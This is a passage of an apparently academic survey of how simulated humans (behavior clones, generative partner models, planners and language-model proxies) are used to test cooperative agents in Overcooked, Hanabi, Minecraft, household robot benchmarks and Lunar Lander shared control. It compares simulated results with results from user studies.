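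The plot shows that the clones missed some styles of human play, but it does not quantify how much they missed. It could not have shown full coverage, since two players with identical shares may still take different routes or react differently when someone blocks them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that the clone covered only some of the human players' patterns on a map of playing styles that a neural network had learned from recorded games.

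Their remedy is a generative model that can produce many partners. It has two networks. An encoder reads a whole recorded game $\tau$ and outputs a distribution $q(z \mid \tau)$ over a short list of numbers $z$, which represents the player's style. A decoder then predicts each action $a_t$ from $z$ and the game so far, $\tau_{<t}$. Training such a model means maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \ln p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

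averaged over the recorded games. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward the distance that the term is meant to limit.) The first part is the cloning objective with a style added. The second is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for style distributions far from a standard bell curve. Because of this penalty, one can draw a new $z$ from the bell curve, keep it for a whole episode, and let the decoder play as a partner in that style.

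To move these partners closer to real people, Liang and colleagues encode a small set of human games, average the values of $z$, and draw new partners from around that average. The draws have the same spread in every direction, regardless of how much the recorded people varied in each.

The method depends on variety in the games it learns from. In one kitchen, cooks could make onion or tomato soup, but the simulated players in one set of training games never used tomatoes, and neither did the partners produced by the generative model trained on those games. The model can also produce styles that nobody has. Liang and colleagues only hypothesize that real players are likely to fall within the range it generates. Their experiment with 80 people tested the agents trained with these partners but did not test whether the partners played like people.

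### Steering a surrogate with words

Drawing a random style gives a tester variety but little control. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, built clones that take a written description of how to behave. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model that can read images receives eight recorded demonstrations at a time and writes a phrase about what sets each one apart.
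2. A second model turns each phrase into a vector.
3. A clone learns to predict actions from the current state and this vector.
4. A separate network learns to generate such vectors from recent images, so that the clone can update its description as it plays.

A tester can then type a description at the start, such as an instruction for a robot arm to grip a box from the right. Although the phrases are called "inner speech", they are captions written after the demonstrations, and nobody recorded what the demonstrators were thinking.

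On a task in which a robot arm turns a box into position, the plain clone succeeded 66% of the time. With settings chosen for success, the new method succeeded 80% of the time, but its behavior was slightly less varied than the plain clone's. With settings chosen for variety, it succeeded 72% of the time and was more varied than the plain clone. Both versions also passed through states much closer to those in the recorded demonstrations than the plain clone did. Part of the gain may not come from the descriptions, because random vectors also improved on the plain clone. Trivedi and colleagues used GPT-4o, which had also written the descriptions, to rate whether the arm followed its instructions.

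Their Overcooked evidence comes entirely from play with other simulated humans. In one kitchen, their agent averaged 151.8 with a human proxy, compared with 115.8 for the plain clone. They present results like this as evidence that their agents can stand in for people, but a stand-in should score what a person would, and a higher score could mean that the agent plays better than people do. The 2025 Minecraft models had firmer support, since Laidlaw and colleagues checked the models' predictions and building speed against real builders.

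In user simulators built on language models, the model writes each message based on an assigned role, a goal and the conversation so far. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, but did not build, an extension of assistance games to chat assistants that would use this approach. It would involve collecting descriptions of tasks that people might want done, prompting a language model to act as someone who wants one of those tasks done, and perhaps training the model further on real conversations.

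A simulator built from a role description needs no recordings from the service under test. But the description usually leaves out most of how a person behaves, such as how much they reveal in one message or when they lose patience. The language model fills these gaps from its general training, so a developer has to compare the simulator with real users afterwards to check whether the model filled them correctly.

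### What a match with recordings can show

A simulated human that predicts recordings it did not train on acts like the recorded people in the situations those recordings contain. Comparing a model's predictions with such recordings is a good way to identify bad ones, such as the PPO builder.

Recordings reveal much less about a new agent, which can create situations that nobody recorded. Suppose two models of a Minecraft player agree in every recorded situation, but no helper in the recordings ever tore down a finished wall. When a helper does so, one model rebuilds the wall and the other walks away. The two models have the same cross-entropy on the recordings, but a clumsy helper could score very differently with each. More recordings of the same kind would not separate them.

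The same experienced human player was the helper in all of the Minecraft recordings. The clone trained only on solo episodes predicted people's actions almost as well when they played with this helper (cross-entropy 2.15) as when they played alone (2.11). This suggests that a competent human helper changed people's next actions only slightly. A trained program might change them more, especially if it makes mistakes that an experienced player wouldn't.

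Yu and colleagues saw such a reaction in preliminary user studies, where people felt uncomfortable when the computer-controlled cook was much faster than they were and left them little to contribute. The researchers therefore slowed it by inserting seven idle steps before each of its moves. They could not have found this problem in recordings of two people cooking together, because neither cook moves at a program's speed.

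## Cooperative games played with cloned partners and with people

Overcooked has become a standard test of whether an agent can cooperate with a partner it has never met. Over 700 papers use the game for this purpose, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers test their agents with both a cloned partner and people, so their results show how often the two tests agree.

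### The game and its five kitchens

In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and a test game lasts 400 steps. The five kitchens pose different problems:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
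- In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, so the cooks have to agree on a direction.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a loop around a long counter, and passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

### The 2019 experiment in simulation

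Carroll and colleagues dropped recorded games that scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone, so the clones learned only from pairs who played reasonably well. This left between 12 and 17 two-person games per kitchen. They split these games at random, half for the training clone and half for the human proxy. They trained several versions of each and chose a pair by hand in which the proxy scored slightly higher than the training clone, because they expected a clone to play worse than the people it imitates. In the first three kitchens, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person, but in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored much lower.

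The main comparison involved three agents:

- The self-play agent learned by playing with copies of itself.
- The population-trained agent learned in a group of three. At regular intervals, an altered copy of the best agent replaced the worst.
- The clone-trained agent learned by playing with the training clone.

Self-play tends to produce private conventions, such as always walking clockwise, that work only with a partner who shares them. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), self-play agents playing Coordination Ring averaged 287 points with copies of themselves but only 41 with self-play agents from other training runs.

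In most kitchens, agents trained with a competent clone from the start let it do the cooking and never learned to play well. Carroll and colleagues therefore began training with self-play and gradually brought in the clone, except in Forced Coordination, where an agent earns no reward unless it learns to do its share.

When paired with the human proxy, the clone-trained agent clearly outscored the self-play and population-trained agents. Those two scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy they had difficulty matching even a plain clone used as the agent.

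In two kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tested planners, which search for the best sequence of moves given a model of the partner. A planner given the proxy itself as its model did well. A planner given the training clone instead often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. To keep the search manageable, both players always took their most likely action, so no random move could break the loop. The two clones were trained on random halves of the same set of games, yet they differed enough to ruin the plan. Real people would probably have broken some of these loops by trying something else.

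### The same comparison with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of the three agents. Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order. The clone-trained agent outscored both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (analysis of variance, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, people also scored significantly higher with the clone-trained agent than pairs of people did with each other.

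The agents therefore ranked the same with people as in simulation, but the clone-trained agent's advantage shrank. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn to work around a partner's quirks, which a fixed clone can't do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play and population-trained agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when someone stood in the way, and people could learn to stay clear of it. The clone-trained agent has fewer such quirks, so people gain less from adapting to it.

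If this is right, the proxy underestimates rigid agents more than flexible ones, which can reverse the ranking of two agents whose scores are close. People can't work around every quirk, however. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for the person to deliver its soup, while the person had gone to fill the bottom one.

Carroll and colleagues present this explanation as a guess. They describe what they saw in the games but do not measure whether people's scores rose faster with the rigid agents. Liang and colleagues later found that players' scores improved from round to round. But their players met a different agent in each round, and about half said they were new to Overcooked, so learning the game may explain much of the improvement.

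The smaller advantage has other possible causes. Carroll and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to poor clones, which give the agent wrong expectations of people. The simulated and human results also come from different agents. After the human study, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulated results, but they did not repeat the study with people. Part of the difference between the two sets of results may therefore come from the change in agents.

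The human results also depend on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which the person did nothing, the game ended early, or the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking, for example by getting in its way. With these games included, the clone-trained agent still beat the population-trained one, but its lead over self-play was no longer significant (p = .06). (The paper reports p < .01 for the overall effect of agent type in this second analysis, but its F(2, 250) = 4.10 corresponds to p ≈ .018.) Removing uncooperative players makes sense in a study of cooperation, but some real users will also provoke a new agent to see what it does, and a clone of two people trying to earn points is unlikely to do this.

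### Why clone-trained agents need a different test

Liang and colleagues used a human proxy to test agents trained with simulated partners, but they did not consider its scores a fair test of agents trained with a clone. They argue that such agents can exploit the proxy in ways that do not work with people. The proxy is also a clone, made by the same method as the training clone, so the two may share faults. An agent that learned to exploit one of these faults in training would then do well with the proxy too.

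The main test was a study with 80 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person played one-minute games with nine agents in random order. The study used Counter Circuit and a harder version of it, Multi-strategy Counter, in which cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can spoil the dish.

Four of the agents learned with ordinary simulated partners. Three of these had partners from a population of simulated players that used no human data:

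- FCP (fictitious co-play) collects self-play agents from several training runs and saves them at different stages, so that they vary in skill.
- MEP (maximum entropy population) rewards the population for varied behavior.
- CoMeDi trains partners that cooperate badly with one another, so that they develop different conventions.

The fourth had a clone of recorded players as its partner. For each of these agents, Liang and colleagues trained a counterpart with GAMMA, their generative model of many playing styles, using the same source of data. These are the average scores with people:

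| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, ordinary partners | Counter Circuit, GAMMA partners | Multi-strategy, ordinary partners | Multi-strategy, GAMMA partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recorded people | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

The ninth agent, GAMMA HA, learned with partners generated by a model that combined the MEP population with human games. It had the highest average in both kitchens, 91.1 and 93.1.

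The comparison between GAMMA HA and the clone-trained agent supports the objection. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA HA learned faster with the proxy but did not end up better than the clone-trained agent. With people, however, it scored 91.1 and the clone-trained agent scored 53.5. This is the opposite of shrinkage, because the large difference appeared only with people. In Multi-strategy Counter, the two agents scored 93.1 and 85.3 with people, a difference that was not significant (p = .43).

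The quality of the clones might explain why only one kitchen showed the problem clearly. Carroll and colleagues had already found that the Counter Circuit clone modeled people poorly. For Multi-strategy Counter, Liang and colleagues collected 38 new games, and the clone-trained agent scored higher than the three ordinary population-trained agents. Training with a clone can therefore produce an agent that plays well with real people, even if its score with a second clone is a poor measure of how well it does so.

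Simulation did give a useful warning about another agent. In an earlier round of human testing, Liang and colleagues compared two versions of GAMMA HA. One adjusted the whole generative model to a small set of human games, and the other adjusted only the part that predicts actions. In Multi-strategy Counter, the first version scored 34.1 with people and the second 103.8. The first had also done poorly with simulated partners, so a developer could have ruled it out before recruiting anyone. The warning applied only to that kitchen, though, because in Counter Circuit the first version scored higher with people, 91.8 to 82.8.

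### How often the winner stays the same

Three later papers each introduced a new way to train agents and tested the resulting agents with both proxies and people. None of these agents trained with the clones used in testing, so the specific problem that Liang and colleagues raised does not apply.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, trained an agent called GOAT against a program that searches for partners the agent handles badly. The search can't simply look for low scores, because it would pick partners that refuse to cooperate. When the researchers tried this, one of the partners it found stood still in a corner. GOAT's search maximizes regret instead:

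$$\text{Regret}(\pi_P, \pi_R) = J(\pi_P, \pi_P) - J(\pi_P, \pi_R)$$

The first term is the score of the simulated partner $\pi_P$ with a copy of itself, and the second is its score with the agent $\pi_R$. A partner that scores 100 points with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so the agent has something to learn from it. A partner that always stands still scores nothing with its copy, so its regret is at most zero. The search is also limited to partners that an existing GAMMA model can produce, which keeps it from producing partners that sabotage the game.

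When paired with the proxy, GOAT beat all four population-based baselines in both Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. In the study with 40 people, it scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that of an agent trained with GAMMA partners drawn from an MEP population. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both agents were close to the best possible score there. Liang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because their agent of the same type averaged 81.1 in Counter Circuit, while GAMMA HA averaged 91.1.

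Kang and colleagues produced varied partners by lowering a simulated partner's reward when it came near certain states, such as standing in a particular passage, so it had to find another way to cook. The main agent then learned with these partners and with copies of itself, without being told what each partner was avoiding. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven types of agent in each of the five kitchens, without knowing which type they were playing with. The new agent came first in every kitchen, both with proxies and with people.

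Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a population of self-play agents on many computer-generated kitchens, then trained an agent called CECP with that population. CECP also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. It never trained in the five standard kitchens, whereas most of its rivals trained separately in each one. Even so, its average score with proxies across the five was the highest. Zhang and colleagues then assigned 73 people to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, where each person played with six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than the others.

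The next table counts the comparisons in which one agent led another when playing with the proxy, and shows what happened to that lead with people. Each kitchen counts separately, except that Zhang and colleagues' averages count as one comparison. For Liang and colleagues, the table compares agents trained with GAMMA partners to agents trained with the population those partners were derived from, and leaves out the clone-trained agents.

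| Study | Agent that ranked first with the proxy | Leads with the proxy | Still first with people | Tied or unclear with people | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Clone-trained | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Liang and colleagues | GAMMA, with three populations | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | GOAT | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kang and colleagues | State blocking | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
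| Zhang and colleagues | CECP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |

The agent that won with the proxy also won with people in 15 of 19 comparisons and never clearly lost. The other four were ties or differences too small to be significant. That is compatible with leads shrinking when people replace the proxy, although larger samples might show a lead in either direction. The table can't show how much the other leads shrank, because most of the papers chart their proxy scores without stating the numbers.

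This record probably makes the proxy look more reliable than it is. In all of these papers, the winner is the method the researchers proposed. A team whose new agent beat its rivals with the proxy but lost to them with people would have less reason to publish. Kang and colleagues also tuned their method separately for each kitchen but ran the rival methods from their official implementations. This may have widened their method's lead in both tests, and when the lead is wide, the ranking can stay the same even if the proxy has a large error. A developer choosing between two similar agents would see a much smaller lead, which the same error could reverse.

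The comparisons are not independent either. Liang and colleagues' paper shares authors with both Chaudhary and colleagues' paper and Zhang and colleagues' paper. Kang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both built their proxies from the recordings that Carroll and colleagues published in 2019. Zhang and colleagues trained the proxy for each kitchen on five recorded games, or three for Forced Coordination. If those few players had unusual habits, several years of research may have favored agents that suit them.

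The count also covers only the winners, and the order of the other agents is less settled, even among tests with people. Liang and colleagues found that training with GAMMA partners gave higher scores than training with the population those partners were built from. But in Kang and colleagues' games with people, the researchers counted 2.1 deliveries per game for MEP and 1.4 for GAMMA. The two studies used different sets of kitchens and different implementations, and Kang and colleagues do not say whether their counts cover both players. Liang and colleagues also note that their results contradict earlier findings that agents trained without human data could beat clone-trained ones. In their own study, the clone-trained agent came third of the four agents with ordinary partners in Counter Circuit but first in Multi-strategy Counter. If the human ranking changes with the kitchen and the study,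 there is no single ranking for a proxy to reproduce.

### Scores and preferences

Testing an agent with a cloned partner can show how many soups the pair delivers, but not what people think of the agent. Liang and colleagues also warn that people can hide an agent's faults by doing the work themselves. In Multi-strategy Counter, people scored slightly more points with the clone-trained agent than with its GAMMA counterpart, but rated the clone-trained agent's coordination lower. One player complained that it did everything itself, ignored the onions left for it on the counter and got in the way.

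In other cases, scores and opinions agreed. Kang and colleagues' agent had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for coordination. Zhang and colleagues' participants found CECP more adaptable and less frustrating than its rivals. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that adjusts to a partner by using a record of their previous games. It outscored its rivals with unfamiliar simulated partners, and people also preferred it. However, the simulated partners were artificial players with their own hidden preferences, drawn from the same pool as the agent's training partners, rather than clones of people.

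The clearest difference between scores and preferences appears in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. Players need to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, so success depends on shared conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a human partner would not immediately understand.

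In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with two agents without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules, and the other agent had learned through Other-Play, a form of self-play designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot and rated it higher on nearly every question, including trust and teamwork. A test that recorded only scores would have missed this preference, even with real people as partners.

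Hanabi also has a shared test with simulated humans. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained human proxies on a large collection of human games. They published only 3,079 games and kept the proxies on their own evaluation system. Developers therefore can't easily train an agent with the exact partners used in the test, which are the same for every team. An agent trained with a clone built from the published games could still benefit from faults that the clone shares with the hidden proxies. And because the test measures how well an agent plays, two agents could get equal scores even if people felt very differently about them, as Siu and colleagues' players did.

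## Goal-inferring helpers in building and household tasks

In Overcooked, both cooks know they are making soup. A helper that has to infer the goal depends more on its partner's behavior. If real people act differently from the simulated human it trained with, the helper may get in their way and work toward the wrong goal.

### The Minecraft helper and 16 people

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft helper with the AssistanceZero algorithm. The helper's neural network uses the game so far to predict which block belongs in each cell of the finished house and what the player will do next. The helper then searches through possible moves, using these predictions to estimate the reward from each.

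PPO, which was also tested, has to learn to predict the goal and act on it at the same time, from the reward alone. A helper that places a block with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so early in training it does better to build nothing. A cloned player needed 200 place and break actions to build alone, 191 with the best PPO helper, and 158 with AssistanceZero.

The main comparison used the piKL builder, which combines planning with cloned behavior, and added two rival helpers. The autocomplete-style helper was trained to predict a player's next action without seeing the blueprint, and it acts only when its confidence in the prediction is high. The imitation-trained helper started from the same network and was then trained to copy an experienced human helper. The first three columns of numbers come from simulation and the last from the human study.

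| Helper | House completed | Builder's own actions | Share built by helper | People's mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete-style | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | not tested |
| Imitation-trained | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | not tested | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

In simulation, AssistanceZero saved the builder 66 actions, or 27%, while the imitation-trained helper saved 4, or less than 2%. The paper reports 1,000 episodes for each helper, but AssistanceZero's margin of error (±11 actions) is almost three times that of the others (±4), which is consistent with roughly 100 episodes. The difference between the helpers is much larger than either margin.

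The 16 participants also used significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (one-sided t-test, p < .05). Laidlaw and colleagues show the size of this saving only in a bar chart, whose axis runs from 40% fewer actions to 20% more. The average saving with people was therefore between zero and roughly 40%, a range that includes the 27% saving in simulation but also much smaller ones. The human and simulated savings are not fully comparable anyway, because participants finished the house each time and the simulated builder left about a tenth of it unfinished.

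The simulated comparison gave AssistanceZero an advantage, because it had trained with the same piKL builder used in the test and neither rival had trained with that builder as a partner. The human study removed this advantage, and people still rated AssistanceZero well above the imitation-trained helper (90% confidence intervals of 2.7 to 3.5 and 1.4 to 2.0). Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, after they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed several more. They described the imitation-trained helper as no help at all.

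The agents ranked in the same order with people as in simulation, but this is a weak test of the simulation. The human expert never played with the simulated builder, so only two helpers have both a simulated and a human result, and a random ranking of two helpers is right half the time. One of the two did almost nothing, so the results show only that the simulation ranked a useful helper above a nearly idle one. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test any PPO helper or the autocomplete-style helper with people, so it is unknown whether the simulation would correctly rank two useful helpers. The expert's rating of 4.0 also reflects the skill of a single Minecraft player.

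### Household helpers tested with a planner and with people

Several household benchmarks allow the same kind of comparison. In the four main ones, real people take the place of the simulated human by controlling a character in a simulated home, but the robot is still simulated. Xavier Puig is an author of all four studies, so they are not independent.

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) tests a helper in two stages. The helper first watches a recording of someone doing a chore, such as putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. It then joins that person in a different apartment and helps with the same chore. The simulated human is a planner that tracks where objects might be, searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and replans at every step. The researchers chose a planner because they expected clones to be unreliable in homes where much of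 what matters is out of sight.

They measured how often the pair finished within 250 steps and how much faster the pair was than the person alone:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{steps alone}}{\text{steps with the helper}} - 1$$

A chore that takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help has a speedup of 0.25.

Six people did 30 of the chores alone, and their speed did not differ significantly from the planner's (p = .11). Twelve people then did the same 30 chores with helpers, in 90 trials. The first helper planned toward the goal it had inferred from the recording. The second used the inferred goal but chose its subgoals with a learned policy. The third planned toward a goal drawn at random. The three helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the planner, and people's ratings of helpfulness, trust and knowledge of the goal agreed with the scores.

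The scores also held with people, except that the random-goal helper had a higher success rate. If the person was trying to put a plate on the table while the helper was trying to put it in the dishwasher, the planner simulating the person would keep contesting the plate until time ran out. People noticed such conflicts and finished other parts of the chore first. Simulation therefore underestimated the worst helper, whose success rate was closer to the others' with people. Carroll and colleagues had suspected something similar in Overcooked, where people seemed to work around a rigid partner's habits, but *Watch-And-Help* has clearer evidence because the researchers saw what people did differently.

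A separate user study had found no significant difference in how realistic the planner's behavior and people's behavior looked. The planner's inflexibility mattered only when a helper worked against it, so a simulated human can look realistic and still respond badly to a poor helper.

A random ranking of three helpers would match the human ranking one time in six. Matching it was easier in the actual test, because a helper with a random goal is likely to come last with any partner.

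### Inferring the goal while helping

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the recording, so the helper has to infer the goal while the person is already working. NOPA, their helper, draws 20 possible goals from a neural network and predicts the person's next 15 steps for each. If the person does something outside a predicted plan, NOPA discards that plan's goal. It then scores each subgoal $e$, such as a fork on the kitchen table:

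$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max\left(L_M(e) - L_H(e),\, 0\right) - L_H(e) - \text{penalty}$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of remaining candidates that include the subgoal, $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the steps the person and the helper would need, and the penalty discourages needless rearranging of the home. If the person needs 40 steps and the helper 10, a subgoal's score before the penalty is 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17 at a probability of 0.9 and −1 at a probability of 0.3. When all the remaining candidates include plates but differ on which table they are for, NOPA can hand the plates to the person instead of guessing.

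The simulated test was close to circular, because the planner that NOPA uses to predict people also controls the simulated human, and the neural network was trained on up to 6,000 episodes of that planner doing chores alone. A large drop in performance with real people would not have been surprising.

Ten people took part in 40 trials, covering ten chores either alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, a helper that always planned for the most probable goal, and one that pursued a random goal. The helpers ranked the same by speedup with people as with the planner that simulated them, and NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between the two (t(9) = 0.87, p = .40). With only ten chores, however, the 95% confidence interval includes zero and extends to about 3.6 times the observed difference. The result makes a complete failure with people unlikely, but it does not show that the simulated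 human predicts NOPA's speedup accurately.

Later papers have built on the method. *GOMA* (2024) studied helpers that talk, using a planner as the simulated human that could also request help with part of its goal and answer questions. In addition, 12 people tried the helpers and rated, among other things, whether they communicated more than necessary, which step counts alone can't measure. *MindZero* (2026) uses NOPA's benchmark and helping planner to test a new way of inferring goals, so the accuracy of such simulated partners still matters for current research.

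### Robots that know the task but not the person's plan

In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated robot an easier problem. The robot and a person have to move two objects to set places. The robot is given both places, but it isn't told which object the person will pick up first or whether the person will move both.

One robot, Learn-Single, trained with a single learned partner, and another, Plan-Pop<sub>3</sub>, trained with three planners that moved one or both objects. The simulated test used ten partners, and each robot had encountered about a third of them in training. In the human study, 30 people each did ten episodes alone and ten with each robot.

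The main measure was relative efficiency, the number of steps a person needs alone divided by the number the pair needs. (The paper's printed formula divides by the larger of the pair's steps and the step limit, which would make the robot's speed irrelevant, but its results with people match the simpler ratio.) With simulated partners, Learn-Single averaged 106% and Plan-Pop<sub>3</sub> a few points less. With people, they reached 134% and 123%, so simulation underestimated how much both robots helped.

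Puig and colleagues conclude that simulated tests can indicate how robots will rank with people. Both in simulation and with people, Learn-Single had the higher average efficiency and Plan-Pop<sub>3</sub> moved a larger share of the objects. However, the two robots' completion times with people did not differ significantly. In simulation, their average efficiencies differed by only a few points, while Learn-Single's had a spread of ±34 points because it helped some partners greatly and slowed others down. Because Learn-Single's lead was so small in both tests, their agreement is weak evidence that simulation can rank robots.

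With simulated partners, Plan-Pop<sub>3</sub> completed 72% of episodes and Learn-Single only 51%. With people, both completed every episode, because people changed their plans to suit the robot or stepped aside to let it pass. A developer who chose by simulated success rate would have picked Plan-Pop<sub>3</sub>, even though Learn-Single had the higher average efficiency.

### A language model as the other person in the house

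*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) used a language model as the simulated human. The benchmark contains 100,000 household tasks described in ordinary language, such as clearing the dirty plates into the sink. Some tasks must be done in a fixed order, and others include steps that only the person can do, such as washing dishes.

The simulated human and one of the robots ran on Llama 3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. That robot used a prompting method called ReAct, in which the model chooses each action from a description of the home and a record of earlier actions. The other robot ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the larger model's successful episodes. The human study had 129 participants across all conditions, including people working alone and in pairs.

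| | Language model as partner | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, partner working alone | 2,519 | 3,047 |
| Steps with the large-model robot | 3,295 | 4,268 |
| Steps with the small-model robot | 3,229 | 3,443 |
| Success with the large-model robot | 73% | 91% |
| Success with the small-model robot | 70% | 92% |

Success rates were much lower in simulation than with real users. Chang and colleagues explain that people adapt to a robot's mistakes, whereas the simulated partner could not recover from them. But people working alone already succeeded 93% of the time, so the robots did not help them complete more tasks. The rates with people were high partly because the researchers had removed tasks that people failed to solve in six attempts.

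Simulation correctly showed that both robots slowed their partners down. The large-model robot increased the number of steps by 31% with the simulated partner and 40% with people. Two people working together needed 2,370 steps, fewer than one person alone, so the tasks could be shared efficiently.

The two robots differed much more with people than in simulation. With the simulated partner, their step counts were only 66 apart, less than the margin of error on either count. With people, the small-model robot needed 825 fewer steps, a reduction of 19%. A developer relying on simulation would have seen little reason to prefer the small-model robot.

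Chang and colleagues attribute this lead to speed, because the small model answers 8.6 times faster. A real person keeps moving while the robot's model computes its next action. If the simulator pauses for each answer, the model's delay doesn't affect the result. The delay might also help explain why the robots took over so little work from people. In simulation, the robot did about 60% of the subtasks in successful episodes. With people, the large-model robot did 16% and the small-model robot 26%.

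*Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) later used PARTNR to study reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models usually take longer to make each decision, so a simulated test that ignores this time could overestimate how useful they would be to someone clearing a table with them.

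## Shared control and physical care

In shared control, a person and a program operate the same machine. The person, called the pilot, gives a command, and the program, called the copilot, may change it before the machine carries it out. For example, if someone landing a drone pushes the stick too far to the left, the copilot can soften the turn. Usually only the pilot knows where the drone should land, but the copilot can keep it level better than most beginners can.

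A program that simulates a pilot has to make the mistakes that people's hands make many times a second, and react as people do when the machine does something they did not ask for.

### How far a copilot may depart from the pilot

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a copilot for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags move from game to game, and their location is not given to the copilot. Its inputs are the lander's position, speed and tilt, along with the pilot's current command. From these it learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected future reward of each action. Landing between the flags earns a large reward, so training favors inferring the landing site from the pilot's commands.

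The copilot does not simply take the action with the highest value, because people steer by watching what their commands do, and they can't if the commands have no effect. It first rescales the values so that the worst action counts as zero: $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \min_{b} Q(s,b)$. Then it keeps every action that satisfies

$$Q'(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q'(s,a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action, and takes the one most similar to the pilot's command. The tolerance $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the worst 0 and the pilot's command 5. With $\alpha = 0.6$, any action worth at least 4 is acceptable, so the command goes through. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the limit is 8, and the copilot substitutes the most similar action worth at least that much. At $\alpha = 0$ the copilot always takes the action it rates highest, and at $\alpha = 1$ it never overrules the pilot.

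### Experts with a fault

Reddy and colleagues made two simulated pilots by training an expert program that could see the flags and then impairing its control. The laggy pilot repeats its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step, and the noisy pilot acts at random on 30% of steps. A third program, the sensor pilot, fires the side thruster that points it toward the flags and never uses the main engine.

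| Simulated pilot | Landed alone | Landed with copilot | Crashed alone | Crashed with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

In a separate test, the best tolerance was 0 for the sensor pilot, whose commands only signal a direction, and about 0.5 for the other two pilots. A developer would therefore need to find out which of these pilots real people resemble before using simulation to set the tolerance for them.

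The effect of a circular test, in which a copilot is tested with the pilot it trained with, also varied. The copilot trained with the sensor pilot landed 46% of the time with that pilot, compared with 0% for the copilot trained with the laggy pilot and 10% for the one trained with the noisy pilot. When the laggy pilot was used for testing, how the copilot had trained made little difference. A copilot trained with no pilot landed 29% of the time, and the one trained with the laggy pilot landed 31% of the time.

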